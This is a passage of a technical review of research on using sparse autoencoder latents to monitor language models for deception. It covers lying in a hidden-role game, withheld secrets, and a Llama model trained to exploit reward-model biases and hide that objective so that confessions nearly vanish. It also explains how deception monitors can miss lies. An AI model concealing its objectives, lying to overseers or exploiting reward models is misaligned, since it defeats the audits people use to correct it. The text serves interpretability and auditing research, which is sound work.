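To separate new information from finer divisions of old information, researchers need to compare individual latents. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), Bussmann and Leask did this by adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one for the same layer and measuring the change in reconstruction error. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents. If the error falls, the smaller SAE lacked the latent's information. If it rises, the smaller SAE probably had the information already and now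 counts it twice.

In one study, researchers started with a 768-latent SAE for GPT-2 Small and added the latents of a 1,536-latent SAE one at a time. They called an added latent "novel" if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE, and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise.

| Latents from the larger SAE | Number | Error fell | Error rose |
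|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

For example, the nearest latent in the smaller SAE to one for the phrase "make sure" had a similarity of only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the error by almost 10 percent. The division between novel and reconstruction latents isn't sharp, since nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 similarity threshold somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues later used 0.4 for two Gemma SAEs.

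Reconstruction latents include those produced by splitting. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers described a latent for days of the week in the smallest SAE that became separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in an SAE with 49,152 latents. The original latent's direction was close to the average of the single-day directions. The larger SAE also had latents that each covered several days.

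A designer could use the same comparison to build a latent family, starting with a broad deception latent in a small SAE and collecting every similar latent in a larger one. This should work for a split like the weekdays, but it would probably miss absorbing latents. The "short" latent had a similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for "S", far below either threshold, so a latent like it could count as novel even though it had taken over part of an old concept.

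Leask and colleagues also found that some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, so the relationships don't form a simple tree. They suspected that these latents were combinations, so they developed meta-SAEs, second-level SAEs that break decoder directions into simpler components. The meta-SAE reconstructed the directions almost as well when they replaced each component with the most similar direction from an ordinary small SAE and retrained the encoder. The larger SAE's latents therefore seem to be built partly from concepts that a smaller SAE also learns.

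In 2023, Bricken and colleagues hoped that a large enough dictionary might reveal the model's true features. Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, and meta-SAEs suggest that latents in large dictionaries are often composite. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique, complete set of basic units, and recommend trying several widths for each task. Their evidence comes from two small models and doesn't include dictionaries with millions of latents. Shi and colleagues add that a meta-SAE analyses only decoder directions and doesn't test when the latents fire or what they do in the model. A monitor's recall depends on when its latents fire, so a meta-SAE can't measure recall.

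### Deciding when two latents match

Similar directions do not guarantee similar behaviour. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or always fire together and have unrelated directions. They also measure similarity by how often and how strongly two latents fire on the same inputs. If $f_j$ and $f_k$ are the strengths of the two latents, their activation similarity is

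$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\langle f_j f_k \rangle}{\sqrt{\langle f_j^2 \rangle \, \langle f_k^2 \rangle}},$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the test text.

In the trading example, the measured similarity depends on whether we compare decoder directions or activations. The broad latent has the same decoder direction in the faithful and absorbing codes, so its directional similarity is 1. But it fires on only 60 percent of deceptive tokens in the absorbing code, which lowers its activation similarity to $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$.

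However, a cut-off on activation similarity can miss a clean split. Suppose one latent divides into several that point in the same direction and never fire together. Each part's similarity to the original is then the square root of its share of the original's average squared activation. This is 0.71 for each of two equal parts but only 0.38 for each of seven, so a cut-off of 0.7 would reject all seven, although together they reproduce the original exactly.

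Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this problem by matching whole dictionaries at once. They treat each latent's share of the total energy as an amount to distribute among the latents of the other dictionary, with a smaller penalty for pairs that fire together. The distribution with the smallest total penalty, called an optimal transport plan, shows where each latent's energy goes. In their model of absorption, the share of the original general latent's energy that goes to the absorbing latent equals the share that the general latent has lost. In the trading example, the plan would send 60 percent of the deception latent's energy to the remaining broad latent and 40 percent to the combined one.

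This method could be useful for deception because it needs no labels. Researchers could take a broad latent from a narrow SAE, find the latents in a wider SAE that receive most of its energy, and add them to a monitor regardless of their descriptions. If the original latent missed some lies, the added latents would miss them too. The exact result also assumes only two latents on each side, whereas in a full dictionary the same energy can be divided among thousands.

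Suvorikova and colleagues have so far tested the method only on SAEs of the same width with different random starting points. In one pair of small SAEs, each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". Almost 99 percent of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only 55 percent of the second's energy. The second was evidently broader, which a yes-or-no match would not have shown.

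Their results also suggest that rare latents are the hardest to reproduce. In six combinations of model and width, the weakest latents, with about 10 percent of the total energy, accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the disagreement between SAEs. The strongest, with half of the energy, accounted for only 16 to 29 percent. Shi and colleagues report a more reassuring result from an earlier comparison of directions, in which 94 percent of the latents in one 3,072-latent SAE had a close match in another that differed only in its random start. But if deception latents are among the weaker ones, a designer who retrains an SAE at the same width can't assume the old monitor's latents will reappear.

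### From spelling to lying

Researchers could repeat the first-letter experiment with lies, but the labels would be much less reliable because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. If 10 of 100 statements labelled as lies were honest mistakes, a perfect lie detector would appear to have a recall of 90 percent, and the labelling errors would look like gaps in the latent.

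The reference probe would also be weaker. The absorption rate includes only cases that the probe classifies correctly, so it excludes any lie the probe misses. A probe trained on instructed lies might fail on a model that hides its own objective, and the measured rate would then exclude the cases that matter most for monitoring.

Step 2 of the measure requires the model to give an answer whose score researchers can track, such as a single letter. A deceptive answer can run to hundreds of tokens, with no one token that makes it deceptive. Chanin and colleagues suggest an alternative that avoids this step and works at every layer. It calculates how much of the probe's signal comes from a given latent:

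$$\text{share from latent } l = \frac{f_l(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_l \cdot \mathbf{p})}{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{p}},$$

where $f_l(\mathbf{x})$ is the latent's strength, $\mathbf{d}_l$ its decoder direction and $\mathbf{p}$ the probe's direction. If the broad latent is silent and another latent supplies a large share, the second has probably absorbed the signal. This version no longer tests whether the latent affects what the model does, so a probe that had learned to recognise the topic of deception would lead researchers to the wrong latents.

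The rate of 0.35 is also a poor estimate for deception. Lies are rarer than first letters and fit a strict hierarchy less well, so absorption should be weaker. A deception signal could still fragment across latents, as the position property did in GPT-2 Small, and none of their labels would have to mention lying.

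## How deception and lying latents behave when models deceive

Several teams have recorded latents while a model lied, kept a secret or gave false answers on instruction. The experiments below give some evidence about whether a latent with a promising label fires when a model deceives, but none of them follows a deception latent across several dictionary widths.

### Silent latents in a game of hidden roles

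*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts the party game Secret Hitler into a test in which lying is the easiest way to win. The model reads a prewritten transcript and joins at the sixth round. It secretly leads the Fascists, who win if the players elect it president. Three of the other four players have just nominated it, and two demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches but also state that nobody can check and that the new president may pardon offenders. The model has lied if it claims to be a Liberal.

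All 38 models lied at least once. The number of games per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10 games. Lying did not require the political theme, since all six models that played a version with snails and slugs also lied at least once.

The researchers used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, the narrowest width in that release. They searched its automatic labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of the latents they found were labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". All four were inactive in most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

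The researchers do not report how many lies they checked or how often each latent fired, so this result does not give a recall figure. In an appendix, they also describe two of the four silent latents as "consistently flagged". That may only mean that the label search kept returning them, but if it means they fired, it conflicts with the main result.

Complete silence would also leave a lot of uncertainty in samples of this size. If a latent fires on none of $n$ independent lies, the 95 percent upper limit on its recall is

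$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is 26 percent for 10 lies and about 10 percent for 30. Repeated runs of one prompt are not independent, so they say even less about lies in other settings.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with honest players. The full prompt states that every player has a secret loyalty and that all roles are hidden, so the secrecy latent may respond to the rules of the game whether or not the model lies. Researchers could check this by making the model a Liberal and asking it the same question, so that the same answer, "I am a Liberal", would be true.

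The wording of the prompt also matters for the silent latents. It introduces "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and includes a law about deception in speeches, so a latent for text about deception should fire somewhere in the prompt, even if it stays off during the speech. The published results do not separate activation on the prompt from activation on the speech. It is also not obvious that a latent for betrayal should fire on the speech, since the model was instructed to play ruthlessly and misleads only imaginary players.

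The four latents also did not activate on selected examples from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from its managers. These lies are closer to what a monitor has to catch, because GPT-4 lied under pressure without being told to. However, Gemma was only reading lies that GPT-4 had told, so a latent that tracks a model's own lies would not be expected to activate.

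### Turning labelled latents up and down

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues tried to stop the lying by steering Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from the company Goodfire. They chose more than 100 latents by hand, with labels related to deception, dishonesty, scheming and identity. On Goodfire's scale, −1 switches a latent off and +1 sets it to its maximum. At either extreme, the model usually kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, or its output broke down. The researchers could, however, stop the model from mentioning bananas by adjusting a latent for that topic.

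They report three exceptions:

- Switching off three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the model's answers became much less coherent.
- Raising a latent for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Raising a latent for "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had otherwise been honest.

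The failure to stop the lies is weaker evidence than it seems. Switching off a latent that is already inactive changes nothing, and the researchers do not report which Llama latents were active during the lies. If they were as inactive as the ones in Gemma, the failed suppression would follow from their inactivity and would not be separate evidence. Turning latents up is also uninformative when the model already lies by default.

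Even an active latent may be only one of several that carry the same information. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push latents beyond their normal range to get interesting results, and they suspected this was because related latents were active at the same time. Changing one latent would then leave the others active. The result from switching off three latents together fits this explanation, although a model that has lost coherence may fail to lie simply because it can no longer play the game.

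### Latents chosen by what they respond to

Researchers can compare activations under two conditions and keep the latents that differ most, instead of searching labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues did this with 149 prompts about insider trading, built from the phrases in Scheurer and colleagues' experiment. They sorted a 70B Llama model's responses by whether the model made the illegal trade, found it but did not make it, or refused. They ranked latents by the difference in average activation between the trades and the refusals, using SAEs of about 65,000 latents for an 8B and a 70B model.

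The two groups formed separate clusters in two-dimensional plots. The latents that separated them in the 8B model had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". None of these labels concerns deception. The comparison did not test for deception either, because a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it.

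The prompts also differed in wording, so latents that respond to the wording could separate the groups without tracking the model's decision. With 65,000 latents and 149 prompts, some latents will differ greatly between the groups by chance. The researchers show the separation in plots but don't report how accurately the chosen latents classify new prompts.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, made a cleaner comparison by keeping the subject matter the same. They asked models to mark factual statements as true or false under three prompts. One called the model honest, one was neutral, and one called it dishonest and told it to assess the statement incorrectly. They recorded activations just before the answer and analyzed them with SAEs that had 128,000 latents per layer for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 16,384 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.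 The datasets ranged from 164 statements about animals to 31,960 assorted factual claims.

The deceptive prompt changed the set of active latents far more than the honest one did. In Llama, average activations under the honest and neutral prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer, while the deceptive prompt caused a sharp drop between layers 10 and 16. The latents that changed most were almost binary, strongly active under one instruction and suppressed under the other. Some indicated deception by being inactive. For example, one of the two most sensitive latents at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, so a monitor that flags deception when a latent fires could not use it.

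These latents may respond to the instruction and not to the lie. Long and colleagues averaged over every answer under the deceptive prompt, but the models did not always obey it. The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of how often they did. Suppose a model is normally right with probability $a$ and reverses a share $q$ of its answers, whether or not they were right. Its accuracy under the deceptive prompt is then

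$$a_{\text{dec}} = a(1-q) + (1-a)q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{a - a_{\text{dec}}}{2a - 1}.$$

| Model, on a set of 4,450 general claims | Accuracy, honest prompt | Accuracy, deceptive prompt | Estimated share of answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.0% | 29.7% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 78.6% | 43.1% | 62% |

By this estimate, nearly four in ten of Gemma's answers in the "deceptive" condition were not lies. A better search for lying latents would compare the reversed answers with the unreversed ones under the same deceptive prompt. Because both groups would share the same instruction, the comparison would exclude a latent that merely detects the word "dishonest".

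The Llama and Gemma SAEs differ in model and training method as well as width, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of width. The Llama SAEs were also trained on the base model, so they may describe the instruction-tuned model's activations less well.

### Many latents for secrecy

Long and colleagues kept only a few latents at each layer, but concealment can involve many more. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) listed more than 100 latents in Qwen3-4B that influence whether the model keeps a secret. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but read the input to part of a layer and predict that part's output through a sparse set of latents. Researchers can then estimate how strongly each latent affects latents in later layers and draw the results as a graph.

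Each of the 100 prompts gave the model a random string, told it to keep the string hidden (or private, confidential or a similar word), and then had a user ask for it. Lim and colleagues call a response deceptive if the model withholds the string. Under this definition, a model that politely declines to reveal a password counts as deceptive, though declining is far from lying.

The researchers started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt and followed the graph towards the output, noting latents with labels about secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a latent if steering it changed the outcome on a prompt. They report 112 latents, but the published list repeats a few, so the number of distinct latents is slightly lower. Six latents in layer 4 and five in layer 6 have the label "secret". Only two labels in the list contain the word "deception", and none mentions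 lying.

Six "secret" latents in one layer could be the result of splitting. If so, a monitor that watched one of them would miss prompts that activated only the other five. But early layers stay close to the words of the text, so these latents may respond to different forms or uses of the word. The labels are too short to show whether they do. The researchers used only one set of transcoders, with latent numbers above 158,000, so they could not test whether a narrower dictionary would have a single "secret" latent.

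The most common latent in the list, "obscuring information" in layer 23, appeared in the graphs of 95 of the 100 prompts. The 100 prompts include those on which the model revealed the string, so the 95 percent figure does not measure recall.

Strengthening two latents made the model withhold the string on 17.3 percent of the prompts where it had revealed it. If the researchers steered each prompt once, there must have been at least 52 such prompts, because no smaller number can produce that percentage. The most common latent was missing from only five prompts in total, so it must have appeared in at least 47 of the prompts where the model revealed the string. As a monitor for withholding, it would have a false-positive rate of about 90 percent or more. It seems to detect that there is a secret, whether or not the model reveals it.

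Steering these latents was far more effective than steering the labelled latents in the game. Reversing the ten most common latents made the model reveal the string on every prompt where it had withheld it. Reversing only "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" also made the model reveal it on all of these prompts, while reversing other pairs from the top ten did so on an average of 45.8 percent. Strengthening the ten latents was less reliable. It made the model withhold the string on 21 percent of the prompts where the model had revealed it, but it also made the model reveal the string on half of the prompts where the model had withheld it.

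The results may differ from those in the game because the methods differed. Lim and colleagues selected latents partly because steering them worked, and they pushed each latent's contribution to minus four times its original strength, not just to zero. Their task was also easier to disrupt. A model that lies to win a game has a reason to lie that doesn't depend on any one word, but their model withheld the string because a sentence in its prompt told it to. Removing the idea of secrecy may therefore have had the same effect as deleting that sentence.

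### Deception latents in three sizes of dictionary

Claude 3 Sonnet is the only model here for which researchers had dictionaries of several sizes and also looked for deception-related latents, but Templeton and colleagues show each of these latents at only one size. The latents for secrecy, for internal conflict, and for openness and honesty come from the dictionary with about 1 million latents. Those for manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time come from the dictionary with 34 million.

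The researchers did not compare the "secrecy" latent in the small dictionary with the "biding time" and "treacherous turns" latents in the large one, so it is unclear whether the first split into the other two. The large dictionary may also have a broad secrecy latent that they did not display.

The closest they came was a map, drawn from all three dictionaries, of the latents whose directions lie near that of the internal-conflict latent, which was active just before the model falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. The map had regions for balancing trade-offs, for opposing principles and legal conflict, and for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt, though they did not form clean clusters. So a wider dictionary could well represent a dilemma about honesty separately from a legal dispute, but the map does not show which of these latents, if any, would have been active before the false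 claim.

| Study | Model | Dictionary width | Sample | How researchers chose the latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLeeuw and colleagues, game | Gemma 2 | About 16,000 | Number of lies not given | Search of automatic labels |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues, insider trading | Llama, 8B and 70B | About 65,000 | 149 prompts | Largest difference between trades and refusals |
| Long and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 128,000 and 16,384 | 164 to 31,960 statements per dataset | Largest change between honest and deceptive prompts |
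| Lim and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Over 158,000 (transcoder) | 100 prompts | Links from secrecy words, then steering |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million, with one width per latent | One prompt for the false claim | Activity just before the answer |

### Four explanations for a silent latent

Splitting is only one possible reason a latent labelled "deception" stays off during a lie. The label may be wrong, the latent may respond to text about lying rather than lying itself, or the model may have no single concept of deception for a latent to match.

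Splitting or absorption would explain the game result if the SAE had a separate latent for lies in elections or games. Such a latent is less likely in a narrow dictionary, and the Gemma SAE was the narrowest in its release. It is still possible, since Chanin and colleagues found absorption of first-letter features at the same width in a smaller Gemma model. The secrecy latent fired and may have absorbed part of the deception signal, but it could equally have been responding to the hidden roles. No one has tested whether it contains a deception direction.

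The labels may be unreliable, because a labelling model is shown only a handful of passages. It may be correct for a latent labelled "misinformation in news contexts" not to fire in a game without any news. It is more surprising that "falsehoods in political speech" did not fire, since the model was lying in an election speech. Perhaps that latent detects something narrower, such as journalists' comments on politicians' false claims. Long and colleagues' results give this explanation some support, because, without using any labels, they found latents that respond strongly to deceptive instructions.

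The sentence "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention deception, and is a lie only because of the role assigned earlier. A latent that learned from novels, news and online arguments might fire when someone accuses a speaker of lying or describes a betrayal, but not when the model says something false without mentioning deception. This explanation fits the game well, and also fits the secrecy latents in Qwen3-4B, which were present whether or not the model kept the secret. For the inactive Gemma latents, it is a guess until someone checks whether they fire on the parts of the prompt that mention deception.

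Finally, the model may produce different kinds of deception in different ways. In the game, it may predict what a winning candidate would say. When told to assess statements incorrectly, it may work out the right answer and reverse it. Two of the ten most common latents in the transcoder study have labels about negation, which models also need for honest sentences. A monitor that watched such latents would raise constant false alarms. If deception is made of general-purpose parts like these, neither a narrower dictionary nor better labels will produce a single latent for it.

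### Observations that would tell them apart

The easiest way to test a latent's label is to write new passages that fit it. Templeton and colleagues did this for a latent that fired on a misspelt variable name in a short program. The latent stayed off for spelling mistakes in English prose but fired on a division by zero, so they described it as a latent for errors in code rather than typos. If the "deception and betrayal" latent stays off during stories of betrayal, its label is wrong or too broad. If it fires on the stories but not on the model's own lies, the label may be accurate, and researchers have to look elsewhere for a sign of lying.

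Researchers could next have the model read the same speech under two roles, once where it is true and once where it is false, and compare the latents at each token. This is simple in the game because an honest Liberal and a lying Fascist can give identical speeches. To tell whether a latent responds to lying or only to the topic of lying, researchers would also need honest text about deception.

| | The model lies | The model is honest |
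|---|---|---|
| **The text is about deception** | A con artist's story that the model falsely presents as fact | An accurate summary of a fraud trial |
| **The text is not about deception** | "I am a Liberal", from the Fascist leader | "I am a Liberal", from a Liberal |

A latent for the topic would fire in the top row, a latent for the model's own lies in the left-hand column, and a latent for the rules of the game in the bottom row. A latent for lies told by candidates would fire only at the bottom left, so it might have split off from a broader latent.

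A direct test for splitting requires comparing SAEs of different widths trained on the same layer. Researchers could run the same recorded lies through each SAE and check whether a broad latent in a narrow one fires on the lies that its counterpart in a wider one misses. The game experiment used the narrowest Gemma Scope width, so they would need to train a narrower SAE to check whether those four latents had already split.

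The absorption measure from the spelling experiment could also work here, because the lie depends on a single word. After "I am a", researchers can compare the model's scores for "Liberal" and "Fascist" and estimate how much each active latent contributes to the difference. The most active latents are often not the most influential. In one factual question that Templeton and colleagues studied, the ten most active latents included only three of the ten with the largest effect on the answer, while the ten with the highest estimated effect included eight. Latents for the faction names would also score highly in the game, so researchers would have to subtract their contributions from when an honest Liberal gives the same answer.

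Researchers can look for a general deception signal by training a linear probe on the model's activations rather than on SAE latents. They would train it on several kinds of lies and test it on a kind left out of training. If the probe detects lies that the latent missed, without flagging honest text on the same subjects, that would be evidence of a common signal. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the probe may have had too few examples or learned the wrong pattern.

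| Explanation | Latent fires on passages that fit its label | Counterpart in a narrower SAE fires on the missed lies | Probe trained on other lies finds the missed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting or absorption | Yes, with gaps in particular settings | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong label | No | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Latent for text about lying | Yes, even when the model is honest | No | Yes, if the model represents its own lies |
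| No single deception concept | No clear prediction | No | No |

A latent can miss cases for more than one reason. For example, a latent for written accounts of lying can miss the model's own lies because it responds to descriptions of lying, and also miss some accounts of financial fraud because a narrower latent activates on them instead. Adding the narrower latent to the monitor would recover the fraud accounts but none of the model's own lies.

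All of these tests are also limited because researchers prompted the models to deceive. They told the model to do whatever it took to win the game, to be dishonest in the true-or-false test, and to hide the secret strings. Latents that respond to such instructions can look like excellent deception detectors. If a model has acquired a hidden objective during training, its prompt may contain no such instruction, and those latents would have nothing to respond to.

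## Hidden objectives and reward-model biases in alignment audits

A language model can acquire a hidden objective in training, such as exploiting the biases of a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Developers use the reward model's scores to train the language model. If the reward model wrongly gives higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, the language model can learn to put chocolate in onion soup.

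Several researchers have looked for SAE latents that track planted objectives. The studies below all used the same dictionary, which Goodfire trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, so their results can show whether a broad latent exists at that dictionary's width. No published study appears to follow a latent for reward-model biases across several widths, so we can only infer what would happen at other widths from other concepts, such as first letters.

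### A model trained to exploit biases and hide it

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a model that Marks and colleagues had created for an auditing game, in which investigators examine a model without knowing what behaviour has been planted in it. Four human teams took part in the original game. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained their public replication in three stages.

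Llama 3.3 70B was first trained on synthetic documents about 52 reward-model biases, presented as the findings of an Oxford study. For example, according to these documents, reward models prefer unnecessary decimal places and health answers that don't suggest seeing a doctor.

The next stage taught the model to act on what it had read. The researchers sampled six answers to each of many ordinary chat prompts, four of them under a hidden instruction to maximise the reward model's score. A classifier counted the biases each answer exploited. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to favour the two answers that exploited the most biases over the two that exploited the fewest. They counted 51 biases at this stage, presumably because the remaining one concerns concealment, and kept five of the 51 out of the training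 data.

In the last stage, Claude held conversations designed to make the model confess. The researchers collected answers that admitted the objective and answers that hid it, then used DPO again to favour the second kind. Confessions fell to nearly zero in 100 test conversations, even when the questioner knew the biases. Two tricks that make a model write outside its assistant role also stopped working. In the original game, the tricks had revealed the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples.

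Whether one latent could track all of this depends on whether the model has a single objective or dozens of separate habits. After DPO, the model exploited the five biases left out of the second stage more than before, which suggests a common objective. When the researchers instead trained the model only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited those five less than before. However, the model had already read about all five in the documents. In another test, the researchers described a new bias in the prompt and checked whether the model followed it more often when they attributed it to a reward model than to a source such as an academic reviewer. The difference for Llama was small, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. So the model seems to have learned something more general than a list of habits, but perhaps not a general aim of pleasing reward models.

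### Latent 30277

Since questioning had failed, the researchers looked at the model's activations. They summed each latent's activation on the assistant token, which marks the start of the model's turn, over all the prompts in their DPO data. They then examined the 20 latents with the highest totals.

One latent, number 30277, was active on the tokens where the model exploited a bias. It fired when the model put a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended films, told users to vote, or laid out a contrast as a list. The researchers concluded that the model had probably learned a common mechanism for these behaviours. If so, a monitor could cover many biases with a single latent.

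They do not report how often the latent fired on exploited biases or on ordinary answers, so its recall and false-positive rate are unknown. In all five published examples, the model adds or arranges something visible. About a dozen of the biases instead involve omissions, such as leaving out advice to see a doctor or avoiding any mention of climate change. An omission has no token for a latent to fire on, and none of the published examples shows whether latent 30277 responds to one.

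The latent is also polysemantic, which means it fires on several apparently unrelated subjects. In the original Llama, which has no planted objective, it fired mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and on text about machine learning. A monitor that used it would probably flag many harmless conversations about science. The latent's response to machine-learning text also weakens the researchers' evidence that the model connects the behaviour with what it read about reward models. They based this on the latent firing on the synthetic documents, but those documents are about machine learning, so it might fire on them without any such connection.

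Goodfire trained the SAE on the original Llama, before the model learned about the biases. If the later training added a new direction to the activations, the SAE had no latent for it and could represent it only through existing latents that pointed in a similar direction. Latent 30277 might then fire on many biases because they share one new direction, and its breadth would be weak evidence of how finely the dictionary divides concepts. A wider SAE for the original Llama might well separate chemistry from machine learning, but the new direction could then activate one of the resulting latents, several of them weakly, or none.

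McGrath, Balsam and colleagues at Goodfire (2024) write in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that narrower and sparser SAEs are better for steering, while classification probably benefits from wider ones early or late in the model. A monitor is a classifier, so this would favour a wider SAE at a different layer, but they base the advice on experience and give no measurements. They also removed about 3.5 percent of the latents before release because they were harmful or never fired. Most of the harmful ones they describe concern graphic accounts of crimes, but an auditor with the public version can't check whether a useful latent was among those removed.

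Finally, the researchers knew the hidden objective when they read the list of 20. An investigator without that knowledge would have seen a latent for technical text and might not have looked further. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game with their replication, and they are unsure whether the latent would have helped an auditing team.

### What a top-20 list leaves out

Ranking latents by total activation favours broad ones. Suppose a list contains the top twenty latents, and the twentieth has a total of 30. A broad latent for exploiting biases, with a total of 100, makes the list. If a wider SAE replaces it with ten variants, each covering a different group of biases with a total of 10, the variants together carry the same signal, but none of them makes the list.

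| How the wider SAE divides the total of 100 | Variants on the list |
|---|---|
| One latent with 100 | 1 of 1 |
| Three latents with about 33 each | 3 of 3 |
| Ten latents with 10 each | 0 of 10 |
| One latent with 46 and nine with 6 each | 1 of 10 |

If the family splits equally into $m$ variants, all of them stay on the list as long as $100/m \ge 30$, so the whole family disappears when $m$ reaches 4. The uneven split in the last row is perhaps more dangerous, because the investigator sees one latent, such as one for decimal places, and may conclude that the model has a harmless quirk about numbers.

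The example keeps the cutoff at 30, although a wider SAE would split other latents too. If every latent split into ten equal parts, variants of the two strongest original latents would fill all twenty places, and the investigator would have to read 200 latents to cover the original twenty. But some latents on the assistant token probably respond to the format of the conversation, which is the same in every prompt, so the SAE is unlikely to split them. These would keep the cutoff high while latents for the content of the answers fell below it.

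Rare biases have the same problem even without a split. The chocolate bias applies only when the user wants a recipe, while the decimal bias applies to any answer with a number in it. A latent that detects the chocolate bias perfectly therefore still gets a low total when summed over all prompts.

Comparing activations with the original Llama would remove much of this disadvantage. If a format latent totals 200 in both models, its difference is zero. The ten variants would each have a difference of 10 if they were inactive in the original model, which could put them all at the top of the list. Sheshadri and colleagues checked what latent 30277 does in the original model, but only after picking it from the ranking. Another option is to group related latents before ranking them, which requires a rule for combining their activations.

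### Latents for hiding the objective

The last stage of training left a dataset that pairs two answers to each question, one hiding the objective and one admitting it. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* describes two analyses of 3,573 such pairs. The first found 43 latents that distinguish concealment from confession, and the second tracked four latents through the three stages of training.

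In both analyses, the model processed each answer without the conversation that led to it. Hoffend averaged the layer-50 activations over the whole answer and passed the average through the SAE. This makes specific latents harder to detect. If a latent's signal is present on two tokens of a 200-token answer, averaging reduces it to a hundredth of its strength, which may be too weak for the encoder to detect. A signal that runs through the entire answer, such as its tone, survives the averaging. Hoffend acknowledges that the method may remove the sparsity that SAEs depend on.

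The count of 43 needs some caution. With 65,536 latents to compare, a few would differ strongly by chance, so the analysis required a p-value below $0.05/65{,}536$, or about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Its text describes paired tests, which compare the two answers to the same question, but the published code treats the concealing and confessing answers as unrelated groups, as Hoffend acknowledges in a follow-up. One latent listed as passing has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, almost six times the threshold. The code also counts differences in either direction, so some of the 43 may fire more strongly during confession, although the text describes them all as concealment latents.

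The wrong test probably did not create the effect. If both groups vary by the same amount, the two test statistics are related by

$$t_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{t_{\text{unpaired}}}{\sqrt{1-\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a latent's values on the two answers in a pair. Answers to the same question are likely to have some similarities, which makes $\rho$ positive and the paired statistic larger. A correlation of only about 0.14 would bring the latent with the failing p-value under the threshold. A corrected analysis might therefore find more than 43 latents, but nobody has published one.

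A more serious problem is that the latents respond to sentences that honest assistants also write. Hoffend describes latent 53054 as responding to appreciative deflection, such as praising the question before avoiding it. Latent 6725 fires on stock phrases in which an AI describes itself. The confessions, by contrast, discuss reward models and flaws in training, so the two sets of answers differ in subject as well as in honesty.

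The table gives the average difference in each latent's activation. Positive numbers mean the activation was higher for concealment. The values for the original Llama come from the first analysis and the others from the follow-up.

| Latent | Original Llama | After documents | After DPO on biases | After concealment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
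| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that the deflection latents, 53054 and 6725, emerge only after concealment training. This fits 6725 well. But for 53054, the original Llama, which had no objective to hide, already showed half of the final difference when it read the same answers. This latent must therefore partly measure the wording of the answers. The last stage also trained the model on pairs of exactly this kind, so the final column may reflect the examples the model learned from. Testing the latents on new concealing answers would show whether they generalise.

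Even so, the table suggests that a monitor that works at one stage could fail at the next with the same dictionary. The signal from latent 33404 fell by about 90% between the first two stages, and the difference for latent 57634 changed sign twice. Researchers comparing widths would need to use the same version of the model throughout, or they might mistake an effect of training for an effect of width.

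Hoffend also tested whether the model responds differently to reward models. The prompt stated a preference, such as one for bullet points, and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. Over 2,250 answers, the model appeared to comply 80.0, 80.0 and 78.4 percent of the time, respectively. This seems to agree with the weak result from the replication's own test. However, the test had no condition without a stated preference, and its automatic check was crude. For example, it counted any answer with more than three line breaks as having bullet points. Many answers might have passed whatever the prompt said, which would hide a real difference.

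### An SAE as one of an auditor's tools

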